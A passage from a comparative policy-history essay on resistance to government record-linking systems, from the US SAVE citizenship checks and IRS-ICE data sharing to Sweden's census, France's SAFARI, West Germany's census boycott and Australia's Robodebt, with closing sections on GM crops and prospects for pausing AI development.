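The largest test of the Act so far concerns Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, or SAVE. Congress created it in 1986 so that agencies could check whether immigrants applying for benefits were in the country legally. In March 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to help states check voters' citizenship, and in May the department launched a much larger system.

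| | Before May 2025 | Since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Mainly people with immigration records | Also citizens born in the United States |
| Search by | An immigration number | Also a full or partial Social Security number |
| Size of a request | One person | A whole list, such as a state's voter roll |
| Records checked first | Homeland Security, State and Justice Department files | Also Social Security files |

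The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how a search works. An election office uploads names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Homeland Security sends them to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether each item matches its file and whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the office supplied only part of a number, the agency gives Homeland Security all nine digits. Homeland Security then tells the office whether it could confirm that the person is a citizen. If Homeland Security could not, even after searching other federal systems and sometimes paper files, the office must ask the voter for proof.

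Immigrants who got a Social Security card before becoming citizens may still be listed as noncitizens in Social Security's records, because they don't have to report the change until they want a new card or claim a benefit. The agency's papers describe its citizenship data as accurate for its own programs but possibly out of date for others. Joffe-Block (2026), in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters*, reports that the voter verification system had mistakenly flagged some foreign-born citizens, and that states had used it to check tens of millions of voters.

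The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025, making two claims under the Privacy Act. The first was that people had given Social Security their details to work and collect benefits, so using those details to check voter rolls was not a compatible use. The second was that Homeland Security had run the new system for five months before publishing anything, although the Act requires an agency to publish a new use and invite comments at least 30 days beforehand. The groups also relied on a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act.

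In internal reviews from July and September 2025, Homeland Security staff called the change "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and warned of false results. When the department published its notice in October, the system was already in effect, and the new routine uses were due to start on the last day for comments.

The government answered that banks, passport offices and the tax service all use the Social Security number as a general identifier, so using it to find the right person's citizenship record is compatible with its purpose. It argued that the late notices had fixed any defect for the future. The old system could not confirm the citizenship of most people born in the country, and states have a legal duty to keep their voter rolls accurate. The states, not SAVE, decide whether to remove a voter.

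These are serious points, particularly the last, and the request for proof resembles the protection that Congress gave benefit recipients in 1988. But the system puts the burden of Social Security's old records on naturalized citizens, who must find their papers to stay registered. The expected benefit is small because few noncitizens vote (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*).

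Sooknanan ruled for the challengers on June 22, 2026, and Homeland Security disabled the new features. Sixty years after Gallagher's hearings, Sooknanan's opinion uses the dispute over the National Data Center in its legal argument against a federal database. It traces the Privacy Act to the center and quotes Carl Kaysen's 1967 testimony about identifying people in the files, probably by Social Security number.

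The order soon lost its effect in four states. Florida and three other states had sued earlier because the old SAVE could not answer most of their queries, and the government settled in November 2025 by promising to keep the new features. In July 2026 a federal judge in Florida enforced that settlement, which restored the features for those four states but not for the rest of the country. Like the FBI's crime computer, which local police used regularly, SAVE now had regular users who would lose something if it were cut back.

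On September 4 the appeals court in Washington refused, 2 to 1, to suspend Sooknanan's ruling. The majority relied mainly on the Social Security Act and on the government's failure to raise its central arguments about that law until after it had lost. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented, writing that the Privacy Act set a low bar for compatibility and that both uses served to establish what a person was eligible for.

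Three weeks later, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court let the enlarged system run during the appeal. It relied on section 1373, a 1996 immigration law that bars officials from restricting the exchange of citizenship or immigration information with the immigration authorities "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The Court concluded that section 1373 "likely supersedes restrictions on disclosure elsewhere in the Code", which would include the Privacy Act. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the section restrains officials who obstruct these exchanges but does not cancel limits that Congress itself has written into other laws. The majority called that distinction illusory.

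The Court accepted that the challengers could probably sue, because a naturalized citizen in Louisiana would probably have had to prove her citizenship again. This was more generous than the result in Laird v. Tatum, the 1972 case about the Army's files, but it depended on the effort the voter would have had to make. A person may still be unable to sue if the government shares their records without consequences for them.

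The September order is not a final ruling. In December 2026 the system is operating and the appeal is still undecided.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Tax records have had better protection, but in April 2025 the IRS agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) information about people under investigation. That summer it handed over thousands of addresses. Many immigrants without legal status pay income tax, in part because the IRS had long promised to keep their returns confidential.

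A federal judge blocked the IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE in November 2025, and a three-judge panel unanimously upheld the decision on September 8, 2026, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. Fox News' *Appeals court upholds order blocking IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports that the judges relied on the tax confidentiality laws, so the Privacy Act did not decide the case. The government had argued that it was using an existing exception for criminal investigations, but that exception requires an agency to already have the taxpayer's name and address, and ICE was asking the IRS for addresses. The injunction is preliminary, and it still protected the records when the appeals court ruled.

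Congress wrote the modern tax confidentiality law in 1976, after the Nixon administration's attempts to misuse returns. It differs from the Privacy Act in ways that matter to a court:

| | Privacy Act, 1974 | Tax confidentiality law, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on new uses | The agency, by publishing a notice | Congress, by amending the law |
| Damages without proof of financial loss | None | $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure |
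| Worst criminal penalty | A $5,000 fine | Five years in prison |

An IRS official who wants to share returns for a new purpose has to find an exception that Congress has already written. The IRS also depends on people filing honestly, and some will stop if they fear that a return will lead immigration agents to them. Robert Burgess made a similar argument about the census in 1957.

A specific law does not always protect records. The confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act is specific too, but the Supreme Court thought section 1373 probably overrides it. The tax ruling came 17 days before the Court adopted that reading, so the government may now try to apply the same reading to tax files. It would have to persuade judges that a home address is information about citizenship or immigration status.

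### What the Privacy Act prevented, revealed and left alone

Nobody records the disclosures that officials decide against, so it is hard to prove what the Privacy Act prevented. Its rules probably stopped many casual disclosures, such as a clerk reading a file over the telephone. The Act gave people the right to see and correct their records, a right that federal employees under investigation in the 1950s had lacked. Lawsuits that relied on the Act kept DOGE out of identifiable Social Security records for about eleven weeks and suspended the enlarged SAVE in most states for about three months.

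The Privacy Act did not durably limit the linking of federal files. Agencies were matching records without consent three years after it passed, and in 1988 Congress chose to supervise the practice. Each time an agency had a strong reason to link files, the routine use exception or a later law allowed it.

The Privacy Act has helped make government record systems visible, though not always in time. The government published at least eight notices between 2001 and 2020 about SAVE, the Homeland Security system for checking immigration status, so a lawyer could show exactly what had changed in 2025. Staff reviews that found the change noncompliant became evidence in court. But NPR reported on the new system in June 2025, four months before Homeland Security published anything about it.

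According to History News Network, the historian Sarah Igo thinks this emphasis on disclosure may even have helped data collection grow, because Congress asked for "still more data" about the files instead of restricting them. Igo and the legal historian Lawrence Capello also argue that the Act taught people to think of privacy as individual ownership of their records, and less as something a society protects together. The first claim is hard to test, since agencies would have had reasons to collect more data anyway. The second fits the lawsuits, in which a program covering most of the country can depend on whether one Louisiana voter has the kind of injury the law requires.

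The Act has never covered the files of private companies, and Congress can override it with later laws. Congress wrote Section 1373 in 1996 to stop state and local governments from withholding information about immigrants. The section does not mention the Privacy Act, but the Supreme Court has now read it as probably permitting citizenship checks on every registered voter.

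## Opposition to state computer systems in other countries

When Congress dropped the permanent privacy board from its 1974 bill, it left people to enforce the Privacy Act mainly by suing. In 1973 Sweden had set up a data protection authority, a permanent public body with powers over how organizations handle personal data. France followed in 1978 and Australia in 1989. West Germany had data protection commissioners and, from 1983, a constitutional ruling as well. People in all four countries had fought over a state computer system, and their experience offers a rough test of whether regulators and constitutional courts preserve limits on such systems better than private lawsuits do.

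### Sweden: the 1970 census

By 1970 every resident of Sweden had a personal number, and the government had moved many of its records onto computers. Swedish law gave the public access to most official documents, so companies could obtain government records and resell them. Kurt Hugosson, a Social Democrat who had run Gothenburg's statistics office, raised the problem in parliament in 1967. A company had microfilmed the records of people applying for housing, put them on a computer and offered them for sale. The government appointed a committee on the subject in 1969.

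Sweden's census of October 1970 became a public controversy, although its questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965. *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) lists the main objections: landlords and caretakers collected the forms and could read them, Statistics Sweden sold personal data, and personal numbers made it easy to link files. The left first attacked the sale of data, and liberals and conservatives then warned of a socialist state that would watch its citizens. The parliamentary ombudsman had to rule on 23 complaints.

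The wider public may have been calmer. In a survey that autumn, 71 percent of respondents thought the census was useful and 13 percent had felt uneasy about some of the questions, though 35 percent saw a risk that the data would leak. Statistics Sweden ran the survey while it was under attack, so the results are probably somewhat biased in its favor.

The census went ahead, but in the spring of 1972 the three non-socialist parties and the Communists together blocked funding for a central population register until Sweden had a data law. Parliament passed the Data Act in April 1973, the first national law of its kind. Anyone who wanted to keep a computer file on people needed a license from a new Data Inspection Board, which could set conditions and revoke the license. The Board could only give an opinion on files that the government or parliament decided to create.

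Ilshammar concludes that the Act restricted access to personal data "at least on paper" while the files kept growing. The committee that drafted the Act included an expert from Statistics Sweden, which depended on personal data and sold it. The final text was a compromise that the agency could accept.

A dispute over the 1980s census shows how little influence the Board's opinion could have. Several people refused to fill in the forms required by a 1984 act. They argued that the act's real purpose was to let officials cross-check computer files, contrary to the Data Act and the Board's advice. According to Lexploria, a county court ordered them in September 1986 to pay their fines of 500 kronor. Since 2011 Statistics Sweden has compiled the census entirely from government registers, without sending forms to households.

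Licensing also suited a country with a few thousand large files better than one with millions of small computers. The computer scientist Palme (1998) argued that fully enforcing the Act would make almost the whole Swedish part of the internet illegal.

### France: SAFARI

In 1973 INSEE, the French national statistics institute, began a project to identify each person in the country by a single number, which the government could use to link all the files its departments held. The project was called SAFARI, from the French initials for Automated System for Administrative Files and the Register of Individuals. INSEE worked on it in secret until March 21, 1974, when the newspaper Le Monde exposed it under a headline about a hunt for the French.

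The government gave up the general linking of files but kept the register. Vitalis reports in *Informatique et liberté* that officials renamed it the "register for the identification of natural persons" and set up a commission that, unlike earlier expert groups, worked in public. In the terms used earlier, part of SAFARI was relocated under a new name.

The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) found few existing violations of liberty and was more concerned about future risks. Its report led to a bill that parliament passed in December 1977. The law of January 6, 1978 created the CNIL, an independent commission on computing and liberties, whose members came mostly from parliament and the senior courts. The law did not ban the number, but it required the government to consult the CNIL and issue a separate decree for each use of the register. Officials could no longer adopt the number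 simply because it was convenient.

That rule slowed the spread of the number but didn't stop it. In 1998, for example, parliament let the tax administration use the number. The CNIL also lost some of its power over state files. Under the 1978 law, the government could override the commission's objection to a state file only if the Council of State, the highest administrative court, agreed. An amendment recorded in Journal officiel de la République française's *Loi informatique et libertés* (2004) rewrote the chapter on lawful processing. Since then, the government has only had to obtain and publish the CNIL's opinion for police and security files.

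In 2016 the French government decreed a single database, known as TES, of passport and national identity card holders, with their photographs and fingerprints. Protests did not stop it. TechCentral.ie described TES as a repeat of the cycle that began with SAFARI, in which officials quietly develop a database and the public protests afterward.

### West Germany: the census boycott

West Germany's parliament approved a census in March 1982 almost without debate and set it for April 1983. The questions were less intrusive than those in the 1970 census. Opponents objected mainly to section 9 of the law, which covered what officials could do with the answers. Local governments could check their population registers against the answers and correct them. Statistical offices could also send individual records to ministries and town governments with the names removed but the addresses included.

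Frohman (2012), a history of the protests, explains why the census alarmed even people with little to hide. The law forbade officials to use the information against anyone, but an official correcting an address could hardly avoid noticing who had been living there illegally. Munich offered census takers a bonus for each unregistered resident they found, and double for a foreigner. The law did not clearly bar the Interior Ministry from passing records to the police.

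The boycott spread from a meeting in Hamburg to about 400 local groups by early March 1983. The government treated the boycott as the work of anarchists and Greens, but its own survey that autumn found that 45 percent of the population, and 31 percent of conservative voters, disagreed that everyone should fill in the census form. Many objectors who would never have joined a street protest went to court. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census on April 13, two weeks before it was due.

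The court's final ruling came on December 15. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) derived from the constitution a right to "informational self-determination", under which people may in principle decide how others use their personal data. Alan Westin had defined privacy in much the same way in 1967. The right has limits, and the state may override it for an important public interest if it follows certain rules:

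- A statute must say clearly what the data are for, and officials may collect only what that purpose requires.
- Nobody may store data on identifiable people for purposes to be decided later.
- Independent data protection officers must take part, because citizens cannot see what happens inside a computer system.

The judges made an exception for statistics. They accepted, as Paul Baran had told Congress in 1966, that nobody can list in advance every question that statisticians will ask. But they required statisticians to keep the records confidential, remove identities as early as possible, and guard against anyone restoring them. The German court made it a constitutional duty to keep statistical and administrative records separate, which American officials had treated as a custom.

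The court upheld all the challenged census questions, although Deutschlandmuseum's *Stop the census* (1983) says that it struck down the census law. The judges voided the three subsections on correcting registers and sending records to ministries and towns. They kept a fourth, which let scientists have records without names or addresses.

The court also took seriously the kind of harm that the US Supreme Court had rejected in Laird v. Tatum. It reasoned that people who expect the authorities to record their presence at a demonstration may stay away, which damages democracy as well as the individual. The court heard the complaints before anyone had received a census form, whereas in Laird the Army had already watched the plaintiffs.

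Parliament passed a new census law in 1985. The cities again asked for freer use of individual records, and the government backed away from the idea after the data protection commissioners criticized it. A second boycott, led by the Greens, had about 1,000 groups by the spring of 1987. This time the police raided homes, offices and print shops and entered boycotters in a national police database. The federal data protection commissioner examined the file, which held about 21,000 names, and concluded that roughly three-quarters were listed for minor offenses that should not have been recorded there.

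The 1987 boycott of the West German census failed. By the following spring, most cities reported that fewer than 1 percent of people were still refusing, and the Constitutional Court had declined to hear new complaints. There was a fair argument for the census, since it counted 2.04 million people in West Berlin, where the city's registers showed 1.88 million. But Frohman finds that local offices widely and intentionally ignored the precautions the court had ordered.

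In 2011 Germany replaced its traditional census with one based mainly on population registers and employment records. This required linking government files by computer, but few people protested. Statisticians could use the registers but could not send census corrections back to them. That ban dates from the 1983 judgment and counts as a durable constraint under the ten-year test, because it still bound officials 28 years later, even though the census had shown them which register entries were wrong.

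### Australia: from the card to the tax number

The Australian government proposed a national identity card in 1985, at first to fight tax evasion and later also to fight welfare fraud and illegal immigration. *The Resistible Rise of the National Personal Data System* (Clarke, 1992) describes a plan to give every resident a number, a card and an entry in a central register. Residents would have to show the card to employers, banks, hospitals and real estate agents, and about 2,000 clerks would have full access to the register. Clarke, a computing academic, campaigned against the card, and his account is openly critical, but it relies on laws and official statements that others can check.

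Australia's opposition-controlled Senate rejected the national identity card bill in December 1986 and again in April 1987. Most of the public had supported the card at first, and it hardly came up in the July election, which the government won. On July 7 a rally against it in Sydney drew half a dozen people, according to the Australian Privacy Foundation, which opponents launched that August. Within weeks, public opinion had turned against the card. In one fortnight The Australian, a national newspaper, received 475 letters against it and 25 for it. Opponents also found that the bill could take effect only through a regulation that the Senate could veto. The government withdrew the bill in September.

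Ministers immediately turned to the tax file number, which the Tax Office had used since the 1930s. In a statement in the PM Transcripts, the government admitted that the number would be less reliable than the card but expected it to bring in substantial revenue. The treasurer promised in 1988 that no other agency would have access to the number system. People who withheld their number would simply pay tax at the highest rate, about 50 percent. Parliament passed the plan that December together with a Privacy Act, which set up a privacy commissioner. Guidelines under the Act barred anyone from using the tax number as a national identification system "by whatever means".

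Clarke (1991), in *The Tax File Number Scheme*, traces what happened next.

| When | New use of the tax number |
|---|---|
| 1988–89 | Child support and student fees, because the law counted them as "taxation law" |
| December 1989 | Compulsory for unemployment and sickness benefits |
| August 1990 | Government announces its extension to the remaining welfare payments |
| Early 1991 | Parliament authorizes matching of records from several agencies |

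The government did not have to argue publicly for the first of these extensions. The law defined "taxation law" as any act that the tax commissioner administered, so the government could widen the number's use by giving the commissioner another act to administer. By 1991 the Department of Social Security, which had earlier insisted that it did not need the card to catch fraud, was matching records for other agencies, much as the card's register would have done.

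Clarke thinks the politicians, the commissioner and the privacy groups were caught off guard. The commissioner had taken office in 1989 and could publish guidelines, but Parliament had written each new use into law. The matching act did include safeguards, such as a published description of the program and procedures an agency had to follow before acting against anyone. These resembled the rules Congress had adopted for computer matching in 1988.

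The worst failure came much later, in Australia. The welfare agency had long compared the income that people on benefits reported with tax records, and staff then reviewed the most suspicious cases. From 2015 a scheme known as Robodebt automated much of this work. It often spread a person's annual income from Tax Office records evenly across the year. If a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and lived on benefits from January to June, the system would assume that she had earned A$1,000 in every two-week period, including those in which she had truthfully reported nothing, and demand money back.

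Robodebt ran until 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and canceled all the debts that relied on averaging. In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted that institutional "checks and balances" should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. King (2023) reports in *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* that the commission also doubted whether the underlying exchanges of tax data were lawful.

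### Regulators, courts and private suits

A regulator's main advantage over a private lawsuit is that it can act before anyone has suffered a loss. Sweden's Board could attach conditions to a file before a company built it. The German commissioners helped prevent the 1985 census law from including provisions the cities wanted, and one of them inspected a police file that the people named in it could not have examined themselves. In the United States, no independent official could order Homeland Security to stop when it expanded its citizenship-checking system without the required notice.

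Regulators were much weaker against governments determined to link files. In Sweden, the government and parliament could go ahead after hearing the Board's opinion. France changed the law to reduce the CNIL's influence over security files, and Australia's Parliament legislated around the tax number guidelines. Australia had a privacy commissioner and the United States did not, yet by 1991 both countries allowed large-scale record matching under rules that dealt mainly with procedure. This evidence suggests that regulators affect how agencies link records more than whether they link them.

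The historian David Flaherty, who compared five countries' privacy systems in the 1980s, warned that data protection agencies could end up merely legitimating new surveillance technology. Ilshammar's history gives this some support, since Swedish officials needed to bring personal files under public control to overcome resistance to computers. An inspector's approval can reassure people about a system they would otherwise have fought. That reassurance can also be justified, since inspectors sometimes found real abuses, as the German police file shows.

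The ANAO, Australia's national audit office, recently counted 6,042 privacy incidents over three years at the agency that pays welfare benefits. It asked regulators to review data-matching arrangements, more than thirty years after Parliament established a commissioner.

The German ruling was stronger than the American Privacy Act because it also bound parliament. Lawmakers had to revise the laws on statistics, archives, identity cards, passports and the police. In 2008 the court extended the right to cover people's computers, and in 2010 it overturned a law that required the storage of communications data. An American agency that loses a case under the Privacy Act may still be able to rely on another statute, as in the citizenship case, or can ask Congress to pass a new one. It is much harder for a German government to undo a constitutional ruling.

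Private suits deserve credit along with the court, because individuals brought the 1983 case. Lawsuits also did more than Australia's regulator to end Robodebt. Such suits are weaker in the United States largely because the rules for suing are narrow and Congress can easily replace the statute that people are suing under. The American tax confidentiality law has mostly held so far without a privacy regulator or a constitutional ruling behind it.

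The comparison has other weaknesses. Germans remembered Nazi record keeping, which the boycotters invoked constantly, and that memory may have made judges and politicians more careful. Parliament can also restrict the right to informational self-determination by passing a clear and proportionate law. Frohman reports that many critics thought the police laws of the following years merely legalized what the police were already doing.

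In 2021 the German parliament made the tax identification number a common identifier for about fifty government registers, over the objections of the federal data protection commissioner. The law provided for much of what SAFARI's designers had wanted.

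## Which conditions made opposition last

American opponents stopped the National Data Center entirely, but within ten years the welfare department was matching its rolls against the federal payroll. West German opponents only got a census changed, but the ban on sending census answers back to the population registers still held in 2011. Several conditions could explain why the smaller victory lasted longer: how soon opponents acted, how open the political system was, who joined them, whether the sponsor needed anyone's consent, how many people wanted the system, what harm critics could prove, whether the work could be moved elsewhere, and whether a permanent body enforced the result.

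### Acting early

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known account of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. He called this problem the "dilemma of control", in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

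Collingridge was right that a technology is harder to control once people depend on it. Hardly anyone lost anything when the Budget Bureau shelved the data center, but the 1974 bills to limit the FBI's crime computer met opposition from police forces that used it every day. His claim that harms are hard to foresee early fits less well. In 1966 Packard, Reich and Baran described much of what later went wrong, including old records that follow people and files that officials reuse for new purposes. They could do so because the computer sped up something familiar, the government dossier, though they wrongly associated the danger with a single data center.

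*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* disputes that Collingridge's problem is a true dilemma, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes it as a frequent tension between what allows people to understand a technology and what allows them to control it. The computing cases support the weaker claim. Two of the longest-lasting limits came long after the practices they governed had begun. Congress wrote the tax confidentiality law in 1976, when the income tax was more than sixty years old, and the German court ruled in 1983 on a kind of survey that the state had run for generations. Neither required anyone to rebuild a machine. Collingridge's argument probably applies better to roads and reactors than to rules about who may use a record.

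It also matters whether opponents face something new. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an innovation more easily than its spread, because copying is easier than inventing. The data center was a new institution, but any agency with two compatible tapes could already link records.

### Political openings and nuclear power

The best comparative evidence on political conditions comes from nuclear power, which many countries adopted and many people opposed at about the same time. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared antinuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Kitschelt rated each state on how easily outsiders could get a hearing and how well the government could carry out its decisions. France, which was closed to outsiders and good at carrying out decisions,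 continued its reactor program. Sweden and West Germany retreated from an all-out commitment to nuclear power.

In *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, Kriesi objected that Kitschelt had mixed a state's formal institutions with the balance of power at the time. Federalism, strong courts and a separate legislature give outsiders access, but they also make it hard for a government to act. Kriesi therefore used a single scale from weak states to strong ones. In a weak state, opponents can often veto a new policy but seldom get the government to adopt and carry out one of their own.

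This describes the American record well. Opponents blocked the data center, FEDNET and the FBI's message switching, but failed to get a permanent privacy board, a ban on military surveillance or a law on criminal records. A veto is enough to stop a proposal, but a lasting limit on how officials use records is a new policy that someone has to write, pass and enforce. France fits less well. Kriesi classed it as a strong state that gives challengers neither a veto nor concessions, but its parliament created the CNIL less than four years after Le Monde exposed SAFARI.

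*Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), a comparison of antinuclear movements in the United States, France and West Germany, called this approach too simple to explain how varied the protests were. The approach also cannot explain differences within one country, since the data center and the FBI's computer faced the same Congress.

Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* tested more explanations on 18 industrial democracies. For each country, Kolb estimated the share of planned reactors that never opened or had to close before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Kolb did not count reactors that closed for purely technical or economic reasons as victories for the movement.

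The anti-nuclear movements did best in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had no nuclear power when the protests began. Disagreement among political leaders had the strongest effect, and public opinion a weaker one. The strength of the protests had no significant effect by itself. France had one of the strongest movements and built nearly everything it planned, while a moderate movement in the Netherlands stopped most new reactors. Open institutions made no difference across all 18 countries, but they did among the 14 that had built a reactor. Kolb argues that governments give way easily before they have spent much money, and that after that, opponents need courts and local governments to get in the way.

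Kolb's results suggest that opponents do better when they act early and have allies in several parties, and the data center's opponents had done both. Early action was not essential, though, because Austrian voters rejected the nuclear plant at Zwentendorf in 1978, by 50.47 percent to 49.53, after it had been built.

Delay costs sponsors of nuclear power more than it costs sponsors of computing. German courts almost never closed a reactor for good, but lawsuits held up construction while interest accrued and safety requirements grew. Kolb cites an estimate that delays and stricter rules raised the cost of German nuclear electricity from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour. A three-month delay costs a database operator very little. When the Supreme Court let the enlarged SAVE system run again in September 2026, Homeland Security could switch its features back on.

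### Whether proof of harm is enough

The Chernobyl accident gave researchers an unusual test of whether harm alone produces opposition. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted the antinuclear protests that one national newspaper reported in each of four countries between 1975 and 1989. They argue that in the first weeks nobody could say reliably which country the fallout had affected most. Protest rose sharply in Germany, modestly in Switzerland, hardly at all in France and not at all in the Netherlands. At one Rhine bridge, officials on the German side kept children off the grass, while the French authorities across the river said the lettuces were harmless.

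German opponents of nuclear power were already organized. Less than a month before the Chernobyl accident, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and one of the two largest parties opposed the plant. The Dutch government, facing an election, postponed its decision on new reactors, which left protesters with little to demand.

Proof of abuse had similarly uneven effects on computing. It seems to help opponents who are already in a position to use it. Pyle's revelations about the Army had an effect because Ervin had a subcommittee, a staff and the patience to keep asking questions. Dale Menard proved that an unfounded arrest record could follow a person for years, and won in court, but within months Congress restored the practice the judge had stopped. When the privacy commission found that the IRS had been giving out taxpayers' addresses,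 Congress passed a law to allow it.

### Ten cases side by side

In the table, each "yes" means that a condition favored the opponents:

- **Early:** the main opposition came before the system had regular users.
- **Split:** politicians from the sponsor's own party joined the opposition. A dash means that parties played little part.
- **Consent:** the sponsor still needed agreement, money or custom from people whom opponents could persuade.
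- **Few backers:** no large organized group outside the sponsor wanted the system.
- **Abuse:** opponents could document misuse of the same system or records.
- **Hard to replace:** no other site, owner or set of records could easily do the job.
- **Later veto:** after the dispute, someone other than the people using the records had to approve new uses.

The openness of the political system is missing because it would be the same for every American case.

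| Case | Early | Split | Consent | Few backers | Abuse | Hard to replace | Later veto | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Data Center | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Stopped | Linking returned by 1977 |
| FBI crime computer | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Survived | Continued |
| ILLIAC IV | Yes | – | No | Yes | No | No | No | Relocated | Continued in California |
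| Cambridge Project at Harvard | Yes | – | Yes | No | No | No | No | Harvard stayed out | Professors took part |
| Army files on protesters | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Army ordered files destroyed | Unclear |
| US tax returns | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regulated | Limit mostly held; in court since 2025 |
| SAFARI | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Reshaped and renamed | Slowed |
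| West German census | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Delayed and reshaped | Limit still held in 2011 |
| Australia Card | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Stopped | Returned by 1991 |
| Lotus MarketPlace | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Withdrawn | Other sellers continued |

Some entries are easy to dispute. Illinois counts as a "no" under consent because the university had signed its contract four years before the protests. The census counts as hard to replace because officials had no other source showing who actually lived at each address, but a town could have sent inspectors. Social Security holds some of the information in a tax return. Whoever judges what was hard to replace also knows how the cases ended, which may influence the judgment.

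With those cautions, the pattern is fairly clear. In four cases the sponsor needed consent, and Congress, Harvard's faculty, the Australian Senate and Lotus's customers each refused it. In all four, the purpose was still served another way. The two limits that lasted longest came from cases where opponents could not stop the project by withholding consent. In both, officials later needed someone else's permission to use the records in a new way.

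### Three pairs

The **National Data Center and the FBI's computer** came before officials in the same winter. They differ in nearly every column, so comparing them cannot show which condition mattered most. Message switching, which the FBI could not add without permission, is better evidence that consent mattered. But the comparison does show that danger to individuals did not determine which system people opposed. The data center was supposed to publish averages, while the FBI already sent arrest records to employers. Congress attacked the data center in the summer of 1966, probably in part because it was still a proposal that Congress could refuse.

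Harvard's faculty refused to let the university join the Cambridge Project, but Harvard professors joined anyway. Kolb borrows an idea from the sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, that disruption works when people withdraw a contribution that others depend on. This helps explain the outcome at Harvard, where the university withheld its name but the project depended on its professors. Protesters at Illinois deprived ARPA of something it needed, a quiet place to run a computer that might do classified work. But NASA's laboratory in California could provide one too, so the protest moved the computer without limiting its use.

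The US Privacy Act and the French regulator each followed a fight over linking government files. American agencies could approve their own new uses of records, and within three years of the act they were matching whole files. French officials needed a separate decree for each use of the national number, and the tax administration could not use it until 1998.

The French advantage came more from making officials ask before each new use than from having a regulator. American tax law works the same way without a regulator, because Congress has to approve new uses. The requirement failed in Australia, where Parliament had to approve most new uses of the tax number and did so within a few years. Having to ask gives opponents another chance to object, but they must still be active to use it.

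The tax and census limits may have lasted for another reason, not in the table. People can spoil these records by lying or not answering, so the officials in charge have their own reason to protect confidentiality. By contrast, hardly anyone can avoid giving Social Security a name and number, and the Supreme Court has probably made that agency's confidentiality rule easier to override. Two cases cannot establish this explanation, but it would explain why statisticians and tax collectors sometimes defended limits that other officials wanted to remove.

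### Genetically modified crops and AI

Opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe led to one of the clearest lasting limits on a technology. Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize*, which is based on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians, examines what that campaign can teach people who want to pause AI development. Between 1996 and 1999, public opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Supermarkets dropped GM products, several national governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and new approvals stopped in 1999. By 2018, European farmers were growing about 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, while Americans were growing more than 70 million.

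Many of the same conditions were present in the dispute over GM food. Companies needed approval for each crop, Green parties in several governments supported the protesters, and shoppers gained little from the product. Documented harm played almost no part. Harrison attributes the change in opinion partly to mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved GM food.

The campaign against GM crops also had an advantage over opposition to data banks, because it could succeed locally. A crop grows in a particular field, so Europeans who did not want GM crops grown nearby got what they wanted even though Americans kept planting them. A person's file can do the same harm from another office or another country.

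In 2023, Harrison doubted that protest would soon produce a pause in AI, because no governing party supported one and developers cared too little about short-term profit for a boycott to hurt them. Those judgments may be out of date, and Harrison discloses having taken part in AI protests. Harrison's argument that companies and users could get around one state's restrictions has aged better. Companies could leave the state, and when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that hides a user's location rose by 400 percent.

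Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (2022), is more hopeful about restraint in general. He lists technologies that governments delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered, and a Soviet computer network called OGAS. He also lists the Strategic Computing Initiative, the Pentagon research agency's attempt to build thinking machines, which it ended in the early 1990s. Officials ended many of these for reasons of their own, such as cost or infighting. Other people kept trying to build thinking machines, so the agency's decision was more like Harvard's refusal than a lasting limit.

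Maas finds that restraint was more likely when a technology took a long time to develop with no profitable product along the way, when a single institution controlled it, and when the public disliked it. The data center had a single sponsor, the Budget Bureau, and drew a public outcry, but it would not have taken long to develop, because Dunn planned to start with tapes agencies already had. Maas thinks all three conditions are weak or absent for AI.

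*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that looks for lessons in the early years of nuclear weapons, reports that new technologies can create brief periods when ambitious controls become politically possible, though most proposals still fail. Watergate created such a period for privacy in 1974. Ervin had a bill ready that included a strong permanent board, but Congress removed the board before the period ended.

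### What ten cases can support

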